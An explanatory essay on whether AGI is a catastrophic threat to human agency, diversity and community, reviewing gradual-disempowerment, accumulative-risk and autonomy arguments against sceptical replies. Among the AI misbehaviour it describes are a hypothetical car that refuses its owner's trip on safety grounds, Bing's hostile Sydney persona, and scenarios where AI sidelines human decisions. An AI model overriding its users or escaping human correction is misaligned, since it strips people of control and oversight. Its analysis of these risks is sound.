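# Should society treat artificial general intelligence as a catastrophic threat to human agency, diversity and community?

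## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it. Much of the public argument about its dangers concerns human extinction, but some researchers worry about a catastrophe that would leave everyone alive. They fear that people would gradually stop making the decisions that shape their lives, come to write and think more alike, and have less to do with one another.

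Whether society should treat artificial general intelligence as a catastrophic threat depends partly on evidence and partly on how one defines "catastrophic" and "treat as a threat". Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite answers because one of them counts only deaths as catastrophic, or thinks treating AI as a threat means halting the technology.

### What counts as AGI

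Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 to two colleagues who needed a book title. They wanted a name for AI with broad abilities, as opposed to programs that do one thing well. Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article. It still has no agreed definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares the main definitions and traces their differences to what each author thinks is worth measuring.

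Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would test whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, would test whether it could go into an average American home and make coffee. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind exclude physical tasks, so failing Wozniak's test would not lower a system's rating on their scale. Two prominent researchers argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already had the most important parts of AGI, although those models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, considers arithmetical and logical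 reasoning necessary for AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that no experiment will settle how to define AGI, because "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept: calling something intelligent, like calling it healthy, both describes it and expresses approval. That seems right, but some definitions are still more useful than others for a given question. The argument about human agency depends mainly on AI replacing workers. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, so it matters a great deal whether AI can do most jobs or only those done on a computer. If AI can prove theorems but can't do an electrician's work, employers will still need electricians. The definition matters much less for diversity and community, because a chatbot that fails every test of AGI could still make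 a billion people's writing more alike if enough of them used it.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

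ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine intelligence, tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a program has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out what the goal is. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Such a wide gap for one model on one benchmark is a reason not to rely heavily on a single score. ARC Prize has said that it does not claim Astra is AGI.

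A more striking result came two months later, on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. According to Alpöge, as reported in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that involved some mathematics he had not mastered. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

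NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk took an AI's mathematical achievement as the arrival of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there is still no car that can drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

Ethan Mollick took a position in between. Writing in November in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judged a newer Anthropic model "almost" AGI. His test was whether an AI matches most human experts at most intellectual tks a person can do with a computer, and he acknowledged that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many. AGI is therefore close on definitions limited to computer tasks, but LeCun's examples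 suggest that it is further off if the definition includes driving or making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Everyday use has grown faster than agreement about any of this. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). In *OpenAI*, a November interview with the company's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, Kantrowitz reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million users in two months. Fry said ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, by the company's own comparison. He said people used it mainly for help with writing and code two years ago, and now also ask about other people, places, money and their health.

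They have also begun to hand over errands. Dots, an OpenAI agent that runs on its own virtual computer, books restaurant tables, orders groceries and drafts emails, and some American subscribers can let it make purchases. These figures are not evidence of harm, but they do mean that a small effect on each user, if there is one, would add up to a large effect on a society.

### Agency, diversity and community

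Human agency is the capacity of people, individually and together, to form their own judgments and to shape outcomes by acting on them. To measure judgment, a researcher can take an AI tool away from its users and compare how well they decide with how well people who never had it decide. To measure influence over outcomes, a researcher has to find out whether outcomes still change when people's wishes change, such as whether a town's planning rule would change if most residents changed their minds about it.

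Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, offer a finer breakdown, meant for animals and machines as well as people. They list seven capacities that come in degrees:

- representing one's situation
- having goals
- forming expectations
- deciding
- planning and keeping track of one's own progress
- learning from results
- doing all of this without outside control

A person can lose some of these and keep the rest. The passenger in a driverless taxi, an example Chai and Railton use for another purpose, gives up planning the route but still chooses the destination, and people don't usually mind that. But a tenant who has let an AI assistant answer every letter from the landlord for two years may no longer be able to tell whether a rent increase is fair. Even if all the letters were good, such a tenant has lost the ability to judge them or to take the task back.

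*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks under 24 headings, one of which is "loss of human agency and autonomy". That heading covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. It lists as possible results people feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

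Someone may feel powerless without having lost any influence. The reverse comes up less often in arguments but matters more for measurement, because a person may lose a good deal of influence and feel fine, and a survey of feelings would not detect the loss.

Diversity here means variety in what people write, think and make, and in the cultures they live in. Homogenisation is a fall in that variety, and it shows up only across a group. Suppose a researcher asks two hundred people for a short story, gives half of them AI help, and measures how alike the stories in each half are. The help could improve every assisted story and still make those stories more alike than the others. Similarly, a restaurant owner can get a decent sign from ChatGPT, but Fry agreed, in his interview with Kantrowitz, with the complaint that signs made this way look too uniform.

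The nearest heading in the repository is "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". Slattery and colleagues use it for AI that produces art, writing, code or inventions and so unsettles economic and social systems that rely on human effort. People may come to value human skills less, creative industries may suffer, and cultural experience may become more uniform. The entry is mostly about livelihoods and esteem, with uniformity listed last. These harms can occur separately. For example, illustrators could keep their income while their work all drifted towards one style.

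Community means the relationships through which people know, help and rely on one another. Researchers can measure it by asking how many people someone could call on in trouble, how many hours they spend with others, or how much they trust their neighbours. If a woman used to ring her brother whenever her car made a strange noise and now asks a chatbot, she may well get better advice, but she and her brother speak less.

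Community has no heading in the repository. It appears under overreliance on AI, which may "weaken social ties", and under the pollution of information, where personalised falsehoods leave people without a shared picture of the world. A single index of "social harm from AI" could show no change while both this second problem and homogenisation got worse, because one leaves people with too little in common and the other with too much. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe any of the risks is, so an entry in their database shows only that somebody has described a harm.

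### Three senses of "catastrophic"

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Such a loss doesn't require any deaths. It would be enough for people everywhere to lose their influence over the future and never be able to recover it. The standard is still very high, because the loss has to be both drastic and permanent.

Disaster planners commonly define a global catastrophe as an event that kills a great many people or destroys a great deal of property. Because deaths and damage can be counted, analysts can set a threshold, compare a pandemic with an earthquake, and say afterwards whether the threshold was passed. But these counts don't measure losses of agency, diversity or community, so they would stay at or near zero however severe those losses were.

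The remaining sense is a severe and lasting loss of a good that cannot be counted in deaths or damage. For example, when the last speaker of a language dies, the death toll of one does not measure the loss of the language. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents and found enough concern of this kind to give it a category, "irreversible change". The category covers deep and lasting damage to a society's organisation, its customs and how its people relate to one another, which later generations might struggle or fail to undo. The review is descriptive and does not assess whether such change is plausible.

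This last sense of "catastrophic" fits the subject best, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Almost every new medium, including television, has made some people mourn a way of life, so regret alone doesn't show that a change was catastrophic. Anyone who uses the word this way to mean more than "very bad" should say how far the good in question has declined, across how much of the population, and what it would take to restore it.

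### What "treat as a threat" commits anyone to

Treating artificial general intelligence as a catastrophic threat could mean as little as funding research. People can support that without much belief in the danger, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a few studies, and the studies are worth having even if they find nothing.

Monitoring indicators is somewhat more demanding, since governments or institutes would have to agree on what to measure and keep measuring it for years. One reason to start early is that 1.2 billion people already use one chatbot every week, so each year it gets harder to assemble a record of how people wrote, made decisions and spent their time before AI.

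Binding limits are a different kind of commitment because they stop people from doing things they want to do. A legislature might forbid companies to let AI make certain public decisions unless a human can overrule it, or restrict how companion chatbots interact with children. Justifying such a rule requires a fairly specific account of what causes the harm and some reason to think the rule would reduce it.

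Slowing the development of AI as a whole is the most demanding response. It would delay the benefits, including results like Alpöge's, along with the harms, and it would require rival companies and countries to act together. Its supporters have to believe that the loss would be grave and hard to undo, and that narrower measures would fail or come too late.

A person may consistently accept research and reject a slowdown. The responses also can't be neatly ranked from mild to strong. Someone who thinks the damage would be irreversible before any indicator detected it has a reason to prefer early limits over waiting and monitoring. Someone who trusts existing law may favour limits on particular products without expecting a catastrophe. A poll that asked only whether AI is "a catastrophic threat" would group these people together or split them at random.

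Some argue that AI could end human influence without a takeover, because institutions largely serve people only as long as they need people, and that society should act before the loss becomes permanent. Sceptics consider this catastrophe speculative, or think fear of it distracts from better-founded concerns. Others accept that AI can damage judgment, culture and social ties, but think society can deal with the damage through laws against specific harms, without declaring a catastrophe.

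## The case that AI could end human influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which companies, governments and individuals keep choosing AI over people because it is cheaper, faster or a better companion, until people have little influence left. Unlike most accounts of an AI catastrophe, this one does not include a moment when machines seize power. It also doesn't require any AI system to rebel or AI's abilities to jump suddenly.

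The paper argues from incentives, history and a few economic statistics. It contains no experiments, so it matters which of its premises are observations and which are predictions.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI models. They make six claims:

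1. Large social systems such as economies and governments are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on human work and thought, people will find it harder to keep them aligned in either way.
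4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

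The argument depends most on its third claim, which relies on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If institutions served people mainly because laws and elections oblige them to, automating most jobs would be much less of a threat.

The first and fifth claims are observations about the present. Economies mostly produce things people want, and companies spend money to influence laws. The fourth is partly an observation too, since recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive. The third is a prediction, and it applies only if AI replaces people in most kinds of work, which is a separate prediction. The sixth depends on all the others.

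The second claim is harder to classify. People clearly vote and shop, but implicit alignment is hard to observe because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, no society has ever been without it. Historians can compare states that depend on their citizens to different degrees, but they have no example of a state that doesn't depend on them at all.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee to show how an economy can meet people's needs without anyone intending it. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one, though hardly any of the farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas who contribute to it know or care about that customer. They do the work because customers pay, and customers can pay mostly because they earn money from their own work. If the customer's work lost its value and nothing replaced the wage, the customer would get no coffee,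 even if the supply chain became more efficient than ever.

The example uses observed figures. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers' pay has made up about 60% for over a century. People also steer the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or refuse to work in an industry they consider harmful. Refusing to work would no longer affect an industry that could replace its workers with AI.

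CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* uses an imaginary hammer manufacturer to illustrate the pressure to replace workers. The owner has known the employees' families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. The owner has to buy the robots too or go out of business.

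Some of the pressure to replace people with AI is unrelated to how well it does the work. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, while AI systems bring few equivalent costs. Expecting automation can also help bring it about. If students avoid translation because they expect AI to take it over, employers will find fewer human translators and have more reason to use AI.

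Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines, which replaced workers in narrow tasks and left them free to move to more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate, and AI can increasingly do both. That AI will eventually do nearly everything is a prediction. Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and finds, in an economic model, that workers' share of GDP converges to zero. Wages in the model converge to the cost of the computing that could do the same work, so they can stay above zero even as workers' share of GDP approaches it.

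Some supporters of the hypothesis distrust economic models of AGI in general, so the case for it can't rely too heavily on such models. *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that economists who write about a world with AGI tend to change a few parameters and leave the structure of society as it is. If that is right, it weakens the alarming models as much as the reassuring ones.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence. They might live on investments, government payments or a universal basic income while the economy grows quickly. More and more of that growth would go into projects such as enormous computing facilities, running calculations that no human understands and that serve no human purpose. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody becomes poorer, because humanity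 could no longer choose what its resources are used for. That is a value judgment, and someone who cares mainly about living standards could reject it without disputing any fact.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Goods made mostly with computing would stay cheap, so a family might have plenty of entertainment but be unable to afford heating.

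The economic prediction is hard to test early because, in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against the prediction. But because the prediction fits both rising and falling wages, people need some other early sign to recognise that it is coming true.

### Culture

The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas, practices and values compete for people's attention, and those that people remember and pass on survive. Some, such as recipes, craft skills, money and ways of settling a quarrel, spread because they are useful. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, as a parasite exploits its host.

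Ideas have always needed living people to carry them, which limited how harmful they could become. A community with useful ideas tended to do well and spread them, while one with ruinous ideas tended to lose out to its rivals, and its ideas disappeared with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, once had thousands of members in the United States and now have almost none. The limit is loose, because a movement can kill people before it collapses. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideologies have driven people to genocide.

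The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but people still did the thinking. If AI systems could create ideas, pass them on and choose among them, an idea could spread even while it ruined the people who held it, or after they were gone. AI could also speed up the competition among ideas by testing huge numbers of stories and slogans to find the most gripping, leaving people less time to learn to resist the dangerous ones.

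The evidence for this is slight so far. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on it, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney still depended on people to post and report the conversations, and AI companies now usually modify their products to suppress it.

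The reasons people let AI into culture are easier to see. Many people can't get as much patience and affection as they want from others, and AI offers both at any hour. It can also tutor and advise far more people than human teachers and therapists could see, and it makes stories and pictures cheaply and on request. Once enough conversation and entertainment passes through AI, avoiding it starts to cut a person off from everyone else. Society also has little experience recognising the risks. People took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and it is harder to become wary of a convincing artificial lover.

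Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists produce remarkable work, and modern tools have helped them share it and strengthen ties between tribes. Yet their cultures have little influence within the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole might become similarly lively but marginal. People would still write novels, but AI would make most of what anyone read or watched, and would choose and interpret much of the rest.

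Absolute disempowerment would mean a culture that people neither shape nor benefit from. AI systems would exchange ideas too quickly for people to follow, and might use people as foot soldiers in ideological conflicts that those people barely understood. This scenario depends on a prediction that AI systems will have something like a culture of their own, with ideas spreading among them without human help.

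Culture is also harder to assess than the economy, because it shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. If AI changed people's values, their satisfaction with their culture would not show that it still served them.

### The state

States need taxes, soldiers and officials, and they have historically had to offer something in return. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence did much to make states more responsive. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry out orders, and they can refuse.

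The closest thing to a test of this argument is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian, and that states that relied on AI for their economy and army could become authoritarian too.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while allowing them little political say. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Norway fits the hypothesis less well, because it has grown rich on oil and remained a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and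 it still taxes its workers.

Pensioners are another difficulty for the hypothesis, because most rich countries look after millions of retired people whose work they no longer need. A supporter can answer that pensioners vote, that they have working children, and that the state still depends on the population as a whole. This is plausible, but anyone who gives this answer accepts that voting provides some protection, at least for a group that no longer works.

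Governments have strong reasons to adopt AI. A country that kept human commanders and analysts while its rivals automated could lose a war. AI can process cases around the clock and apply rules consistently. It also appeals to rulers who want control, because an AI system that stays under control does not take bribes, build a following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

In relative disempowerment, the state might work better, with less crime, less petty corruption and quicker services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, and citizens would find the results hard to understand or challenge. Protest would lose much of its force against a government that could predict it and did not need the protesters' labour. In absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people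 as a nuisance to manage. People would live under laws they couldn't understand without AI, and the state might exclude human judgment from important decisions as a source of error or a security risk.

States' past dependence on taxpayers and soldiers is well documented, but it is a prediction that they would withdraw rights they have already granted once that dependence ended. Evidence from oil states supports this prediction only partly, since many of them never granted those rights.

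### How losses in one system spread to the others

Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both, so one could object that the three systems keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can also cause harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Governments have used their control over information to justify seizing property, and popular prejudices have led to discriminatory laws.

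These examples support the claim that influence can work in either direction, but many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking, and public attitudes turned against it. The checks worked, though slowly, in societies where people still had votes, money and jobs. The hypothesis therefore needs the stronger claim that AI would weaken the checks faster than people could use them.

Its best argument for that claim concerns the most popular remedy for mass unemployment. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now live on the government's payments, while the government no longer lives on their taxes. Economic power has shifted from the people to the state, and everyone depends on the state to behave well just as its reasons to do so are weakening. Similarly, a government with the power to protect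 people from manipulative AI content would also have power over what they could read. Giving voters more direct control would make the state more responsive, but also more exposed to whatever AI had done to the voters' opinions.

People in all three systems also have their own reasons to favor wider use of AI, so no conspiracy is needed. AI companies have reasons to lobby against regulation, states to race one another, and people who love their AI companions to fight the stigma attached to those relationships.

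*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and makes culture the starting point, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. On this view, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then to weak economic regulation, then to more AI, which distorts culture further. Kulveit and colleagues don't give culture this priority, and their argument works without it, since the loss of human influence could equally well begin with jobs. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance these changes would provoke.

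### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

A year before Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguished two routes to existential catastrophe. Decisive risk comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that build up and weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

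She compares an accumulative catastrophe to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does. A decisive catastrophe has one source and quickly affects everything. In an accumulative one, many different AI systems, none of which has to be an AGI, each damage some part of society. The damage combines, so each new shock does more harm than it would have done to a healthy society.

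To illustrate this, she imagines a "perfect storm" in 2040, which she calls MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Citizens censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

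Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what happened. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The figures are part of a thought experiment, not forecasts.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with society breaking down, whereas the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear might leave a society that runs very smoothly but gives people no say. Stronger power grids, backup systems and public trust would help against her scenario but would do little to preserve human influence in theirs. In her scenario, the warning sign would be institutions becoming fragile, while in theirs it would be institutions that worked well but had stopped responding to people.

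Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. She acknowledges that the hypothesis needs testing and suggests computer simulations of how the harms interact.

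### Krook's claim that lost autonomy is itself the harm

Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop giving people what they want. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that there would be a catastrophe even if people got everything they wanted. He imagines an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests and gives better advice than any human could. People would have every reason to follow it when choosing a job, a partner or a candidate, and would eventually stop making important decisions themselves.

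He makes four assumptions. The first is that people have autonomy and that no reward can make up for losing it. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will hand over more decisions as AI improves, until deciding for themselves makes no sense. The fourth is that institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones.

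Driverless cars show how this could happen even when the motives are good. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. He then imagines a car designed to prevent harm. One wet night it refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it rates the roads as dangerous. That assessment may be correct, but the owner has still lost the freedom to decide that the party is worth the risk.

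Krook's main comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court gives someone else control over a person's money and life choices. The singer Britney Spears was under one for 13 years, with her father in charge, while she continued to perform. Krook thinks an AGI could do the same to all humans for their own good. He also recalls that American slaveholders defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy, though few people now think happiness would have justified it.

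One weakness of these comparisons is that a court imposed the conservatorship on Spears and slaveholders used force, whereas someone who follows an assistant's advice can usually stop. Krook argues that this freedom may not last, because people who stop making decisions may lose the skill, and insurers, employers and courts may penalise anyone who insists on deciding without AI. He reports some relevant studies, but the complete loss of skill he describes is a prediction.

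Krook assumes that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy. This is a moral claim that no study could confirm, and it is stronger than his argument needs. People often give up some autonomy, as when they join an army or take a job with fixed hours, and many think the exchange worthwhile. His argument would still work if he claimed only that permanently losing most of one's autonomy is a grave harm, even in comfort, which many more people could accept.

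### Why aligning each AI system would not be enough

Much AI safety research tries to make each AI system do what its designers or users intend. The hammer example shows why Kulveit and colleagues think this would not prevent disempowerment. Even if every robot in the factory did exactly what the owner asked, the workers would still lose their jobs, because competition forced the owner into an outcome the owner didn't want. In the same way, many AI systems that follow the instructions of competing owners could produce a society that none of the owners would have chosen.

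Human influence could start to decline well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, which may win by being more efficient even as their work reflects their human members' values less and less.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a serious challenge to this part of the argument. It accepts the danger that power will concentrate but doubts that everyone would lose it. A few dozen people would control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were truthful and obedient, the systems could warn them that their competition was leading to disaster, and these people could then make a deal with each other. This small group might therefore keep its influence even if ordinary people lost theirs.

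Most people would find little comfort in the distinction, since they would have lost their influence either way. But it affects how we classify the outcome and respond to it. If a small group kept control, the remedy would be to spread power more widely, and recovery might be possible if the group changed its mind or lost power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, delegating a great deal to AI is not a catastrophe as long as people can still change its goals and take decisions back.

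### What supporters of the hypothesis would do

As a first step, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. For governments, they suggest measuring how complicated legislation has become and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. These measurements could show that the hypothesis is wrong, so they would be useful even to people who doubt it.

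They next propose limiting AI's influence directly. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. *Position* argues for passing its token tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that she recommends "strategic friction", in which designers deliberately build in points where a person has to stop and think. That would also help people keep their skills.

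All of these limits have an economic cost, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try harder to evade them as that cost rises. A country that imposed them alone might fall behind countries that did not, and the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard the limits mainly as stopgaps that depend on international cooperation.

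They also propose strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that faithfully argue for the people they represent, and a requirement that AI's work in law and science be understandable to humans. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human values. But they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi, a sympathetic commentator, agrees and finds all the known options horrible.

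## The case that the threat is speculative or misplaced

Much of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis consists of predictions. Sceptics object that its supporters treat a possible outcome as a probable one. Other critics object that talk of AGI draws attention away from harms that companies cause now, even if the danger is real.

### A chain of assumptions

A permanent loss of human influence would require at least five things. AI would have to become able to do most work, and employers and governments would have to adopt it widely. Institutions would then have to stop serving people they no longer needed. People would have to fail to stop this, and be unable to reverse it later.

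Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five happening is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 8%. Someone who finds every step plausible can easily overlook this and think the ending is likely.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy wrote the survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) to rebut such objections. They quote an older version, in which catastrophe requires several steps and the failure of any one "would negate the apocalypse". They answer that AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it grows more complex. This answer is weak because harm today doesn't show that the later steps would follow.

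A better reply is that the result depends on how many steps the sceptic divides the story into. If a sceptic split "employers and governments adopt it widely" into separate steps for companies, ministries and armies, and gave each a 60% chance, the total would drop below 3% although nothing about the world had changed. Another is that the steps affect one another. A government whose rivals have automated their armies is much more likely to automate its own, so it would be wrong to give that step the same 60%.

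Another reply is that a chain of steps fits a single event better than an outcome with several causes. A rocket reaches the Moon only if every stage works, but people might lose influence through the economy, culture or the state. If each of these routes had an 8% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 22% if they were independent, and about 12% if they shared four of their five steps. The routes do overlap, since all of them need capable AI that people adopt widely. Having several routes still makes the outcome more likely, but nobody knows how far they overlap, and so how much more likely it is.

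Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that breaking one link may not end the danger. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, society could still be fragile because so many organisations have already built it into their work. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without one powerful bank causing it. Many connected banks gradually become less able to absorb a shock, and nobody notices or corrects the problem in time.

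Two researchers on a panel in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) would each remove a different link from the chain. Benjamin Boudreaux expects a "slow-moving catastrophe" of worsening harms to institutions and human agency, which he thinks doesn't require AGI. Jonathan Welburn fears that the owners of AI could end up holding all the wealth and making all the decisions, but he considers this a temporary state that might harm several generations. If Welburn is right, the loss would not be existential, but it could still be catastrophic in the sense of severe and lasting. The chain argument is therefore more effective against claims of permanent loss than against claims of grave harm.

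### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller account of why the early steps might take decades and the later ones might not happen. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. In their sense, a normal technology can transform society, as both of those did, but it spreads slowly, and people and institutions decide how to use it and can keep control of it without drastic policies.

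"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the slower process by which organisations change how they work. Its main precedent is electricity, whose benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

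Adoption is slower still where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution is sensible. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

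Skeptics distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their work they hand over to it.

Slow adoption at work is less reassuring about AI's effects on culture and community. A lonely teenager can start confiding in a chatbot without the years of testing that a hospital has reason to give a diagnostic tool. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a precedent in social media, where researchers find it hard to trace harm to a product and regulators have been slow to act.

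Their other main argument separates capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they argue that a capable system threatens human control only if it also gains power, which people can withhold. A company could let an AI system draft payments but not send them, have auditors check its work, and install a cut-off that stops it when it behaves oddly. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI, much as factory workers came to run machines.

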